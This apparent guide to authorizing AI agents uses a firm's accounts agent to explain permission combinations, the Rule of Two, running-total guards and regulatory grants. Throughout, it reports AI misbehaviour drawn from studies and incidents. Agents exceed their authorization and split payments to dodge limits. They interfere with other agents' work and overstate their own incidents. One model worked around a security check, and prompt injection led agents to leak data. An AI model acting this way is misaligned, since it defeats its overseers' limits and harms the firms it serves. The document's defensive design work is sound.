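A firm can avoid most permission prompts by letting the agent work without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach. This works very well for a coding agent that edits a copy of a program, because the firm can throw the copy away.

The limits can affect how well the agent works. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict controls on networks, files and administrator privileges, and found that the effect on success and cost varied by model. Most benchmarks run agents with few of these restrictions, so a firm should test its agent in the sandbox where the agent will run.

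A sandbox helps much less when the agent's job is to affect things outside it. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, by the security company Permit.io, argues that an agent with powerful credentials is still powerful when fully isolated. The accounts agent has to reach the payment system to do its work, so the sandbox has to leave that connection open. The sandbox would stop the agent from damaging the firm's computers, but not from paying the wrong account.

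Fine-grained permissions don't have to mean many prompts. Suppose each of the firm's 1,000 monthly invoices takes five tool calls. If a person approves every call, they get 5,000 prompts a month, or about 240 every working day. Code that checks the fields, amounts and suppliers can allow the routine calls and block the forbidden ones without asking anybody. People would then see only the work the manager has left at assist, perhaps 100 scanned invoices and 150 larger or unfamiliar payments a month. Someone could read these properly because there would be only about 12 a day.

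This shifts work from the reviewers to the engineer who writes and maintains the rules. That work is worthwhile for "update supplier" and "create payment", where changing one argument can turn a routine call into a serious loss. It probably isn't for reading invoices or drafting notes, which can run in a sandbox under a single broad permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such controls by the attacks they stop, how often they block legitimate work, and how much they burden users. The manager could track the last two each month. If the rules keep blocking correct payments, her staff will soon ask the engineer for an exception, and the easiest exception to write is one that allows everything.

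## Finding dangerous combinations before granting them

Suppose the accounts agent passes one test on changing suppliers' bank accounts and another on scheduling payments, and the software limits each skill to the right fields and amounts. If the finance manager grants both skills, the agent can replace a supplier's account number with a stranger's and then send the payment for that supplier's next invoice to the stranger. Each step is within its limits, and neither test covered the two together. The manager can look for such combinations on paper before the agent does any work.

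### Separation of duty

Firms have long dealt with this problem by giving the two jobs to different employees. Clark and Wilson brought the practice, called separation of duty, into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divide a purchase into four parts: approving the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and approving the payment. Someone who can do all four can order and pay for goods from a company that doesn't exist, and the books will still balance. If a different person does each part, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud.

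In the strict version, nobody holds both powers. In a looser, "dynamic" version, one person may hold both but can't use them on the same transaction. Nash and Poland give an example of a dynamic rule from real commerce and argue that software can implement it efficiently. For the accounts agent, such a rule might block it from paying any supplier whose bank account it has changed.

Two copies of the same agent don't count as two people, because the same forged email could fool both. The manager should therefore give one of the two duties to an employee, or to ordinary code if the decision is simple enough.

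### The Chinese Wall

A new permission can also be dangerous because of what someone has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out a rule that analysts at financial firms must not advise a company while they hold inside information about its competitor. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements on this had the force of law.

Brewer and Nash group files by company and put competing companies in the same "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any company's files. After that, she may open only files on companies she has already looked at or companies in a class she hasn't touched. If she starts with Oil Company A, she can go on to Bank A but not to Oil Company B. Because each analyst can see only one company per class, the firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class.

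The accounts agent would need a similar rule if it helped negotiate prices. After reading one supplier's confidential quote, it shouldn't write to that supplier's competitor in the same conversation. Unlike an analyst, an agent can start a new conversation with no memory of the old one, as long as it hasn't saved any notes.

Brewer and Nash noticed the same kind of leak between people. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files could copy something into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read it. They therefore let someone write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential information about any other company. They exempt "sanitized" information, which anyone may read because it has been disguised to hide which company it came from. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, criticizes the write rule because it lets each person write to only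 one object, and only early on. He proposes adding new walls as information spreads.

### From 286 combinations to four tags

Suppose the firm has divided the agent's work into 12 units. They form 66 pairs and 220 triples (12 × 11 × 10 / 6). At five minutes each, reviewing all 286 would take about 24 hours, and a thirteenth unit would add 12 pairs and 66 triples.

A quicker method is to tag each unit with its effects and decide which sets of tags are too dangerous to allow together. Four tags cover most of what matters here:

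- reads secrets
- takes in untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider could have written
- changes records
- sends something outward

A grant *G* carries every tag on its units, so if T(*u*) is the set of tags on unit *u*, then T(*G*) = ∪ T(*u*). The manager rejects *G*, or looks at it more closely, if T(*G*) contains a forbidden set. Four tags have only 11 combinations of two or more, so she can consider every one.

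OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly recommends recording the expected effect of each capability and testing combinations that could create a new risk, such as access to sensitive data together with the ability to send messages outside the company. It also warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The firm would then have to change its tags.

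*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) describes Kirin, an early system of this kind that checked Android apps before installation. Kirin compared the permissions an app requested with nine rules, most of which named two or three permissions that were harmless separately. One rule rejected any app that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could record a call and upload it. Of 311 popular apps, 10 broke a rule. After a closer look, Enck and colleagues decided that five of these had a reasonable need for the permissions they requested, but that users should be extremely cautious about installing the other five.

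Kirin's rules therefore meant nobody had to examine 301 of the apps, but the rules were wrong about half of the rest. A firm should expect similar results from its tags and treat a forbidden set as a reason to investigate, at least where an employee can grant an exception.

Tags also miss any effect that nobody thought to list. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the firm to a contract, which none of the four tags covers. The manager could add a fifth tag, but she won't foresee everything, and some failures become visible only while the agent is working.

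### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known forbidden set for agents comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in something they read. If an agent has all three capabilities, an attacker can send it an email asking for the private data, and the agent may well send the data back.

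A single tool can have all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public posts by anyone, open private code and publish changes. The ability to communicate is also easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image whose web address contains that data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. It lists three properties and says an agent should have at most two of them in one session:

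- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something, such as a record) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the firm needs some other reliable way to check them.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send a message only to trusted recipients or after its user has checked the draft. An agent can also switch properties partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This resembles the Chinese Wall, since what the agent has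 read limits what it may do next.

In *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He thought an agent that combined untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any system that matters. An agent without B can change things freely, but only in places such as a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

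Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it much stricter for an accounts agent. Almost everything the agent can reach matters, so the agent nearly always has property B. The rule then forbids it from both reading outside text and changing or sending anything in the same session, unless something checks the action. Matching an invoice breaks this rule even without other units, because the agent reads a supplier's document and records a match in the accounting system.

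The Rule of Two is also too lenient in one respect. It lets an agent that reads nothing from outsiders change bank accounts and schedule payments, since that involves only B and C. Separation of duty would forbid this, because one mistake about an account number could send money to the wrong place even without an attacker. The finance manager therefore needs both rules. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

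### Approval, or a model that resists

When an agent needs all three properties, the Rule of Two usually relies on a person's approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test of such approval that Anthropic published in August 2026. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", which decides such requests automatically, would have blocked 89%.

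A clerk who sees a dozen payments a day may be more careful than a developer who sees a stream of prompts. Even so, the manager shouldn't assume the clerk will catch nearly every bad action.

Agents may also learn to ignore planted instructions, but the evidence for this in 2025 was poor. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to defeat 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could keep adjusting their approach succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

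By August 2026 the results looked much better. A company hired by Anthropic tried 72 prompt injection scenarios on Anthropic's coding agent, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation. By the zero-failure formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 4% if the attempts count as 72 independent trials, one per scenario. Even the lower rate would matter, because an attacker may be able to send thousands of emails and needs only one to work.

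Better models weaken the case for strict rules where mistakes are easy to undo. For secrets and payments, removing one of the dangerous properties is still more dependable, and the ability to send things out is often the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't try to keep planted instructions out. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement.

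### Permissions that create permissions

Checking tags works only if the list of units describes everything the agent can do, which it no longer does if the agent can hand out permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies how hard the problem becomes in that case.

They represent a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by testing for certain rights and then performing basic operations, such as adding a right or creating a new user. For example, one command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before.

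Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. They showed how to construct a permission system that imitates any given computer program and leaks a right only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will stop.

This doesn't mean that nobody can prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No method works for every grammar, but people have proved that particular languages are unambiguous. Some restricted kinds of permission system also have a general method:

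- If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe. Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems aren't very realistic, and a command in one of them can't even create a file and give its creator ownership. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in part of the original analysis that several textbooks had copied. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds.
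- If no command can create new users or objects, the table has a finite number of possible states, so a computer could in principle check them all.
- Jones, Lipton and Snyder designed a system in 1976 for which the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

The finance manager can avoid the problem by keeping the table fixed while the agent works. The agent shouldn't be able to change permissions, create logins, install tools or start helper agents with rights of their own. She should refuse a proposed unit called "set up new users in the accounting system", because the agent could create a user with any of the combinations she has forbidden.

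### How many conditions a failure needs

Checking pairs and triples could still miss a danger that needs four or five units together. NIST, the US standards agency, has studied a similar question about ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known faults. For example, a fault that occurs only when pressure is low and volume is high requires two conditions.

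In a comparison of faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, a single condition was enough to trigger 29% to 68% of the faults, depending on the software. One or two conditions accounted for 70% to 97%, up to three accounted for 89% to 99%, and no fault needed more than six.

This is useful because a few tests can cover every triple. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but NIST gives a set of 13 tests that includes every combination of values for any three settings. The manager could use such a set to choose test invoices, treating features such as "scanned", "foreign currency" and "part delivery" as the settings.

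NIST's findings apply directly to the ordinary code around an agent, including its tools and the rules that limit them, but they are a weaker guide to the agent itself. A conventional program usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur together, but an agent may fail only sometimes, so one test of each kind of invoice isn't enough. The manager would need 3,887 clean trials, 299 for each of the 13 kinds. Attackers also search for combinations that cause failures, so a failure that needs five conditions may not stay rare.

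The dangerous combinations of permissions described so far need only two or three parts. This matches NIST's pattern, but the reason may just be that people notice small combinations more easily.

### The check for the accounts agent

The manager tags each of the 12 units according to what its tools allow, even if its description is narrower. Every unit that reads the inbox gets the first two tags, because the inbox contains suppliers' confidential prices and anyone can send email to it. Payments count as sending something outward.

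| Unit | Reads secrets | Takes in untrusted text | Changes records | Sends outward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match typed invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Match scanned invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Correct addresses and phone numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Change a bank account | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Ask for a missing order number | Yes | Yes | | Fixed template only |
| Put a doubtful invoice on hold | Yes | | Yes | |
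| Schedule payments under $500 to known suppliers | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule other payments | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Write other emails to suppliers | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Look up a supplier online | | Yes | | Yes |
| Answer staff questions | Yes | | | |
| Write the monthly spending report | Yes | | | |

She doesn't count the fixed template as sending outward, because it has almost no room for stolen data. She then applies three rules:

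1. No session may read secrets, take in untrusted text and send outward unless a person approves what it sends.
2. No session may take in untrusted text and change records that matter unless code or a person checks the change.
3. The agent may never both decide on a bank account change and schedule payments. This rule names the units because tags could miss the pair. If a clerk passed on the request, the agent wouldn't need to read any untrusted text.

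The first rule flags 31 of the 66 pairs and 155 of the 220 triples. The manager doesn't have to review them one by one, because they all have the same cause. Nearly every unit reads secrets, so a session is dangerous whenever it can both read outside text and send something out. She can fix most of the problem by dividing the work into sessions with separate tools and no shared memory.

| Session | Units | Supervision level | What makes the combination acceptable |
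| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Matching, contact details, requests for order numbers, holds, bank account changes | Autonomous-sampled, but assist for scanned invoices and shadow for bank accounts | Code checks every match, and only fixed templates go out |
| Paying | All payments | Autonomous-sampled for small payments to known suppliers, assist for the rest | The agent sees no text from outside |
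| Writing | Other emails to suppliers | Assist | A person approves every email |
| Searching | Online lookups | Autonomous-sampled | The agent has no access to the accounts |
| Reporting | Staff questions, monthly report | Autonomous-sampled | The agent can read records but not change or send anything |

The link between reading and paying needs the most care. When the agent matches an invoice, it fills in a form with four fields: supplier number, order number, invoice number and amount. Code accepts the match only if the order exists and is unpaid, and the supplier and amount agree with it. This would also stop the agent from paying twice for a bill that arrived by both post and email. The paying session receives only the checked numbers, which serve a similar purpose to Brewer and Nash's sanitized information. If the reading session could also pass on a note such as "urgent, pay today",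 an attacker could write that note.

The manager keeps the third rule on file even though bank account changes are at shadow, so the agent can't make them. Units gain autonomy one at a time, perhaps months apart, and whoever promotes the second unit may not remember the first.

She still has to look for combinations that the tags don't reveal. For each unit, she asks whether it can change something that a check relies on. Correcting phone numbers can, because an employee phones the supplier at the number on file before anyone changes the supplier's bank account. The agent corrects numbers with little supervision, so a fraudster could email a new phone number one week and a new bank account the next, and then answer the employee's call.

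The firm can keep a second phone number for each supplier, copied from the original contract into a record that the agent can't edit, and use only that number to confirm a change of bank account. Having a clerk approve the agent's corrections to phone numbers wouldn't help much, because the clerk has no better way to spot the fraud than the agent does.

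## Catching authorized steps that add up to unauthorized behaviour

Suppose a known supplier sends the firm an invoice for $1,900 that is due today. The accounts agent can schedule only payments under $500 without approval, but its payment tool accepts part payments because some orders arrive in several deliveries. The agent schedules four payments of $475. Each is within the limit and goes to the right supplier for a real order, but together they total $1,900, which the finance manager meant to approve herself.

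Neither checking combinations of units in advance nor separation of duty catches this, because the agent uses only one unit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure a compositional authorization failure, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together violate what the user authorized. They study guards, which are software that allows or blocks an agent's actions as the agent proposes them, and how much a guard misses if it checks each action separately.

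### Running totals for split payments

The guard can add the payments up. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₋₁ are the payments it has already counted and *a*ₙ is the new one, it lets the agent schedule the new payment alone only if

*a*ₙ < $500 and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *C*

where *C* is the limit on the total. Otherwise the payment goes to a person. The manager has to decide which payments belong to the same total.

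| What the total covers | Limit | Effect on the four payments | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One invoice | $500 | Stops the second | Misses a job that the supplier bills as four invoices |
| One supplier over 30 days | $1,500 | Stops the fourth | Also stops the fourth $400 payment to a supplier that bills weekly |
| All unsupervised payments in a day | $12,000 | None | Limits losses but doesn't detect splitting |

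The first total should cause no false alarms, because an invoice for more than $500 was never part of the unit. If each invoice is a separate task, a grant that allows only one payment, as ToolFence's can, has the same effect. The second total sends some ordinary payments to a person, so the manager might set a higher limit for suppliers that bill often. The third mainly protects against an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake. If the agent schedules about 40 small payments a day, averaging $200 each, it normally spends about $8,000, so a limit of $12,000 leaves room for a busy day.

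Spot checks are a poor substitute. A reviewer who looks at one payment in 20 has an 81% chance of seeing none of the four. If she does see one, it is a correct payment of $475 to a real supplier, so she has no reason to object unless her screen also shows the other three.

All copies of the agent have to share the same totals. Suppose the supplier's total is $950 and two copies check it at the same moment. Each calculates that another $475 would bring it to $1,425, which is within the limit, so both payments go through and the total reaches $1,900. The code therefore has to check the total and record the new payment in a single step.

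Pandey and colleagues tested a guard that keeps a running total of disclosed information instead of money. They gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and ran it 60 times in each condition. With no guard, the agent disclosed too much in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it did so in 20 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, it never disclosed too much, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 runs of two harmless versions of the task.

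The zero is close to guaranteed, because that guard blocks exactly what the experiment counts as a failure. The 20 is more useful. Each disclosure served the user's purpose, so a guard that checks only whether an action fits the purpose would not block it. A second model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much in 60 runs under any condition, so whether an agent exploits the gap depends on the model.

### A leak that no single run reveals

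A running total works because the record of the agent's actions contains all the evidence. Pandey and colleagues' main example is harder. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week. The assistant is allowed to reveal when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy.

Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting at another time, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the calendar is identical except that the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, because the slot is free and the message doesn't mention an interview. But the runs differ only in the reason the user is busy, which the assistant wasn't allowed to take into account. If that reason changed the assistant's choice, someone who knew its habits could infer from the offer of slot 11 that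 the user has an interview.

For any run *r*, let *x*(*r*) be the request, *D*(*r*) the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, and *O*(*r*) what it discloses. The user's authorization then requires, for every two runs *r* and *s*:

if *x*(*r*) = *x*(*s*) and *D*(*r*) = *D*(*s*), then *O*(*r*) = *O*(*s*).

This rule restricts pairs of runs. A single run can only be compared with itself, and it always discloses the same thing as itself, so every run obeys the rule when taken alone. Suppose a guard examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, meaning it never flags a run that obeys the rule. Then it can never flag any run, and it misses every leak of this kind, however intelligent it is.

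The proof is short because its result follows mostly from how the rule is defined, and its ideas come from older research on computer security. A guard that examines single runs can still catch these leaks if the firm tolerates false alarms. For example, it could block every message the assistant writes after reading why the user is busy, but that would also stop nearly all the legitimate messages.

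Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same request. An assistant that picks a free slot at random might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without leaking anything, so one pair of different answers is weak evidence of a leak. If the assistant offers slot 10 in 60% of runs for an ordinary meeting and 40% for an interview, an auditor would need about 97 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible assistant.

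### What nine models caught

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the scheduling assistant. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and presented each one three times, which gave 30 trials per model.

When the models judged one step at a time, eight of the nine never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials with a leak and in 1 of 30 without one. The models weren't simply lenient, since all nine blocked an obvious violation, a message forwarded to an outsider, in all 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight models caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

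This is strong evidence that the models lacked information rather than intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how well a comparison would work in practice, because Pandey and colleagues report no matching figure for pairs of harmless runs. A model that objected to any difference would also have scored 30 out of 30.

Pandey and colleagues then looked at the published designs of six existing safeguards, from asking a person to approve each tool call to systems that track where every piece of data came from. The two most thorough could handle seven of the paper's eight kinds of failure. None of the six compares runs, so they all miss this kind of leak. The comparison is based only on the designs, without running the software.

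It is much less clear whether agents leak this way in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The first analysis reported a leak, but when the researchers read the raw messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both versions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one. Anyone who compares runs needs to decide beforehand which differences matter.

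### Comparing runs or withholding the reason

A firm rarely has two matching runs to compare, but it can make them. Suppose the accounts agent writes to tell suppliers when they will be paid. It may use the due date and whether the invoice matched an order, but it must not reveal that the firm plans to replace the supplier. In a test environment, an engineer can run the same invoice many times, with a note about the plan in the supplier's record for half the runs, and compare the dates the agent promises. If the dates are later when the note is there, the agent is using information it shouldn't.

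This takes little more than a night of computing when run as an occasional audit. Using it to guard live messages would at least double the computing needed for each one, delay it, and produce false alarms whenever the agent's answer varied by chance.

Withholding the note is simpler, because nothing the agent writes can depend on a note it never receives. Pandey and colleagues recommend the same for the calendar, where a tool could give the assistant a list of free slots without the reasons for the busy ones. But some of those reasons would have been useful. An assistant that doesn't know the user is on a flight until noon may offer a meeting at 12:05.

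For emails to suppliers, withholding is better than relying on approval. A clerk who approves one email at a time judges single steps, as the nine models did, and a promised payment date of the 28th looks normal on its own. Approval still helps catch rash promises and other mistakes visible in the email itself.

### Ordinary pressure and authorization drift

These hidden leaks are probably rarer than plain overstepping. The overall rate in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was 19.2%, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, reasoning effort and framework. The framework alone could matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one framework and 18.9% in another.

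More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures, conveyed through sources such as messages, files and earlier records, and 17.6% of the time under planted malicious instructions. A firm that defends its agent only against prompt injection will therefore still see a good deal of overstepping.

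Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since whatever makes an agent ask may also make it hold back. The simulated user was also ideal, because it always replied and refused every proposal that went too far. Still, the finance manager can easily give the accounts agent a "pass to a person" option in every session.

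Zhang and colleagues' tasks were short. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, look at how agents move beyond their authorization over several steps. They define authorization drift as an agent expanding what it does beyond its authorization while it pursues the user's goal, with no outside instruction to do so. The agent may drift in four ways:

- data, by reading information it wasn't supposed to use
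- tools, by using ones outside its permitted set
- scope, by taking on more than the user asked for
- time, by carrying on after the work should have ended

In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email, and the contact record she provides is enough to write it. The agent also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut, and tested 13 models. The six models that finished at least 90% of their tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in 3% of runs but finished only 27% of its tasks. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that finishing tasks and overstepping were uncorrelated. The most likely reason is that Cao and colleagues included some much weaker models, and a model that does very little has few chances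 to overstep.

The high rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if trial agents drifted in at least two of eight attempts, and they planted details in the tools' output that made the shortcut look like a natural next step. Some of the boundaries were unwritten professional norms, which the agent had to guess. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found the legitimate route workable in only 70% of them. Still, on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished without drifting, so most of the drift was avoidable.

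The timing is more useful to a firm than the rates. Agents tended to collect too much data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and to extend the scope or duration of the work between 60% and 80%, so a separate control for each would help. The firm could limit how many records the accounts agent may open for each invoice. It could also end the agent's session as soon as the agent has recorded a match or passed the invoice to a person, so that it can't go on to chase the supplier about something else.

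A firm that tries such controls should count completed tasks as well as violations. For one model, a framework that separates planning from execution reduced drift from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the agent's task completion rate fell from 94% to 23%.

### Touching another agent's work

An agent can also drift into work that belongs to somebody else. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tests pairs of agents that share a system. Each agent has permission to act on the other's work, but its written instructions assign it only its own work. In one simulation, both agents prepare software releases and compete for the same machines.

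Kanchi varied whether an agent was rewarded for outperforming another agent, whether its list of possible actions included actions on the other agent's work, and whether the list stated what it would gain from them. Each of three models ran 52 times under each combination. No agent interfered with the other's work when the list left those actions out, even though the tool for them was still available. When the list included the actions and stated the gain, and the reward was competitive, the models interfered in 18, 48 and 52 of their 52 runs. With an independent reward instead, they interfered in 0, 6 and 3.

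A firm should therefore avoid ranking its agents against each other, and each session should list only the actions its own units need. Leaving an action off the list doesn't block it, though. In an earlier, smaller test with a different simulation, one model interfered in one of 10 runs without any such listing.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs. About 88% of their refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% cited whose work it was. They might be more likely to cross the boundary where doing so looks harmless, such as when the accounts agent tidies up a payroll department record. Kanchi notes signs that Opus 5.5 had detected that it was in a test.

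In the second simulation, two agents each had to resolve a security incident by a deadline, and both could succeed if they behaved properly. Without protection, one agent missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with one model and 14 of 40 with another. When code blocked every action on unassigned work, this never happened. A smaller model that approved or refused each action worked almost as well.

Neither defence covered harm that an agent did through its own work. Agents sometimes overstated how serious their own incident was and so moved ahead in the queue. In one run, this made the other agent miss its deadline. The accounts agent could cause a similar problem if two copies shared the $12,000 daily limit and one marked all its invoices as urgent. The firm can prevent that by having code set each invoice's priority from its due date rather than from what the agent reports.

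### Incidents at the laboratories

AI developers have seen such failures outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work unattended for very long periods. The model often kept trying when a control stopped it. In one case it worked around a security check through steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

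The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls these authority failures, because the agents used access they already had. He distinguishes them from containment failures, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. A stronger sandbox helps only with containment failures.

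An agent can also behave in unauthorized ways while keeping to its task. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic concluded that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. A guard that checked only whether the agent was still working on its task would have found nothing wrong, much like the stated-purpose guard on the calendar task.

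Smaller cases look more like everyday office work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases, lists 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. The agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if somebody had applied it. This is fairly reassuring about detection, but the catalogue can contain only incidents that someone discovered, so it wouldn't include an agent that hid the evidence well.

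### Monitoring whole runs and training for intent

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases or the false alarm rate, but says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

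Unlike a running total, this kind of monitor can detect problems that nobody thought to count. But it is less predictable because it relies on a model's judgement, and it examines only one run at a time, so it can't reliably catch the calendar leak. The firm should use both methods for payments. The totals stop the split invoice immediately, and a monitor can check the day's log each afternoon, while the firm can still cancel payments. A false alarm then takes a clerk a few minutes to check, and a correct one could save the whole sum.

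OpenAI also trained its new model to remember instructions over long runs, where it had found its models were worse at doing so, and the new model stayed within its instructions for longer. Training has an advantage over every guard, because an agent that respects what its user meant may avoid problems that no rule covers. But a firm that buys its agent can seldom train it this way and can't easily check whether the vendor has succeeded. Pandey and colleagues add that this kind of good behaviour is specific to a particular model and may not carry over to the next one.

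The finance manager can still choose between models on this basis. In a test copy of the system with the running totals switched off, she could give each model a $1,900 invoice that is due today, a $500 limit and a tool that accepts part payments. A good model would pass the invoice to a person. She would then switch the totals back on for the model she chose, because even a long run of correct decisions can't rule out an occasional split payment.

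## Widening, splitting and withdrawing units after deployment

The finance manager's grant suits the agent and the invoices she had when she wrote it. Both will change, so she needs a way to widen a unit that has done well, split one that turns out to contain two kinds of work, and withdraw one. Regulators are already doing this in public with AI that renews prescriptions in Utah and driverless cars in California.

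### Nearly 200 drugs in one grant

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires each agreement to specify the number and types of users, any geographic limits and the safeguards, so the state has to describe the unit before granting it.

Utah's first medical grant went to Doctronic, a company whose AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and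 recent lab tests, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

Supervision loosens in three phases. A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first threshold, 250 prescriptions, originally applied to the whole list of 192 drugs. The drugs fall into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood clots has only five. If requests were spread evenly across the list, that class would move to lighter supervision with the rest after only six or seven of its own prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

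The table compares the two rules with a still finer one, assuming that the groups are the nine classes on the list.

| What advances together | Units | Prescriptions to review first |
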